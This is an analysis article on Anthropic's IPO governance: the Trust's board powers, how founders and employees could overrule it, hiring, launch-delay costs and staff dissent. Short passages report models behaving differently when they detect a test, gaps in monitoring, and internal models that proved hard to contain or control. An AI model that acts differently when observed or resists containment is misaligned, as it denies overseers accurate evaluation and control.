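Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in late October. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems fair. The directors it had chosen by October (Liddell, Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings) also made their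 careers outside AI safety. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

The Trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than its four of seven seats suggest. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May, and the Trust still had an empty seat on 7 October, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the charter for the listing requires additional approval for one of the Trust's seats.

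### How founders and employees could overrule the Trust

If the directors chosen by the Trust voted to withhold a powerful new model that the founders wanted to release, the founders couldn't vote those directors out, because only the Trust can remove them. The founders would have to change or abolish the Trust's powers.

The charter that loops examined allowed the Trust's stock to be turned into ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The agreement that set those terms stayed private until Anthropic filed it with the S-1 in October 2026.

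Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that under the new structure the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the Trust. Anthropic does not list the matters on which Class E stock votes, or state the majority required, on the cover of the filing, but leaves both to the body. Popular AI describes these matters as "specified protections", and if Mowshowitz is right, they include the Trust's powers.

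In the imagined dispute, four founders would first commit the Class F share to the change. The employees would then vote their Class E stock. If enough of them agreed, the Trust would lose its power to block the release. Otherwise, the founders would have to accept the Trust's directors or persuade them.

If each employee has one vote, those who joined after 2024 could pass a change without any votes from earlier employees, whether it required a simple or a two-thirds majority. Excluding the founders, Anthropic had about 5,293 employees at the end of September, and at most 933 of them had been there at the end of 2024. That leaves at least 4,360 newer employees, more than the 2,647 votes needed for a simple majority or the 3,529 needed for two-thirds. The earlier employees could block a change on their own only if it needed more than about 82% of the votes.

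A 2026 recruit such as Karpathy belongs to the same class of voters as someone hired in 2022. Anthropic's cover page states that Class E stock goes to "our employees, excluding our co-founders", and does not distinguish between them by hiring date. Employees may not all receive the same number of shares, however. To outvote the newcomers, early employees would each need nearly five times as many votes as a newcomer.

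Outside stockholders would find it hard to defend the Trust in court. Sharma explains that an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keeps them throughout the lawsuit. Even if only half of Anthropic's 13.22 billion outstanding shares carried votes, 10% of the voting shares would have cost $80 billion at the closing price on 3 December. Sharma also lists the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share as able to enforce the agreement, but does not list Class E holders.

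OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is a reason to doubt that employees would side with an overseer against their chief executive. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He did so within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A later review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the staff were not opposing a safety decision. But many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale at risk. Anthropic's staff would face a similar conflict of interest if the Trust's directors stopped a profitable release, and they could cast formal votes as well as threaten to resign.

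### Asking candidates about a worthless share

How employees would use those votes depends partly on why they joined. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) says Dario Amodei is reportedly worried about sudden wealth, including whether Anthropic can keep people who are committed to its mission. Fore also cites an Axios report that Anthropic tests for this commitment in "culture interviews" by asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

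One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy. That answer doesn't suggest weak commitment, because a person can hate losing money and still support the decision that caused the loss. Rejecting everyone who admitted to minding would mostly select people who lie well.

The question is also easy to prepare for, especially since Axios published it in August. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 60 care mainly about the mission and 40 mainly about money, and 57 of the first group pass. If only 12 of the second group pass, 83% of those who get through care mainly about the mission. If coaching raises the 12 to 28, that share falls to 67%, only slightly above the 60% among all applicants.

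All five hires CRN named had joined before Axios reported the question, and it is not known whether Anthropic asked them it. It is hard to infer their motives from their former employers, and any of them could care about both safety and money.

Anthropic's donation program may weaken the influence of personal wealth, because about half the staff have pledged shares to charity. It does not remove the conflict, because someone who plans to give away shares worth $5 million also wants the price to stay high, and may feel more justified in wanting that.

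### Faster development and better security

None of the five works mainly on safety. Their work could still affect safety, even if their motives are good, because a delay costs Anthropic more when it has more computing power to pay for and more customers waiting.

Sharma suggests that companies test this in advance by calculating what a 90-day launch delay would cost. The $69.8 billion Anthropic expects to pay under its commitments in the year to September 2027 averages about $17.2 billion per 90 days. That is 13% of the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted on hand before the IPO, and Anthropic would still earn revenue from its existing models during the delay, so it could afford to wait. The greater pressure would come from customers moving to a competitor and from a falling share price, which this calculation doesn't include.

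Anthropic has also recruited people to make its systems harder to attack, including Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who previously worked at Meta. In August the company was advertising more than 500 jobs, including 47 in security, about 90 in sales and more than 60 in AI research and engineering, according to Fore. These numbers are an imprecise measure of the company's priorities, because some of the research jobs may have been in safety and one experienced specialist can matter more than several salespeople.

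Security and safety work overlap. A security team tries to stop intruders from stealing a model, since a thief could run the stolen copy without Anthropic's safeguards. Safety researchers also have to find out whether the model behaves badly when nobody has stolen it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does some of both. Before each release, it studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic may delay or restrict the model because of what the team finds.

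Experienced operators could plausibly make an AI company safer. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, considers monitoring Anthropic's weak point. The company has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes more of its code. Extending monitoring to every deployment is largely an engineering job, which involves recording what thousands of machines are doing, restricting who can copy a model and making sure the alarms work. Boyd ran systems of comparable difficulty at Microsoft, so he may well be more useful here than another researcher who is worried about AI but has never run a large system. However, there is no public evidence that he has improved Anthropic's monitoring.

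No public evidence links any of the five to a change in Anthropic's safety policy, and none of them has a post with formal authority over it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in 2023, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate to leave release decisions to the board. That is because the policy leaves most of those decisions to management.

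### Dissent among the staff

Several employees have made their worries public. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned on 8 September and left the AI industry. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

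Coxon's case suggests that recruits from rivals don't necessarily care less about safety than other staff. He joined from OpenAI earlier in 2026, attracted by Anthropic's reputation for safety, and did the same kind of work as Karpathy. He left about ten weeks before the listing, and if his shares had the usual one-year cliff, he gave up all of them.

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that the company did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the risk from current models was low. He felt able to contradict the optimistic account weeks before a share sale, and he still had his job when State of AI published its article.

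Anthropic's S-1 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported, so State of AI was only partly right to expect the company's lawyers to present such fears as ordinary business risks. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

In July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories came from several companies, so the total does not show how common this view is at Anthropic. Mowshowitz took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

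On 24 November, five days after the listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold models back. The word "many" leaves the number of employees unclear, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

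Six days later, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining the next frontier model. This went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the S-1, and the timing is consistent with staff pressure still working at a listed company. But Amodei and his employees may equally have been reacting to the same test results. He had been calling for a slowdown since September, and Anthropic has not said that the staff's objections changed his mind.

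Employees still matter even if they didn't cause the delay. Gadinis points out that at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. At Anthropic, the people who train and run a model are the most likely to notice early that it is dangerous, and they now include Karpathy, Boyd and Nordeen.
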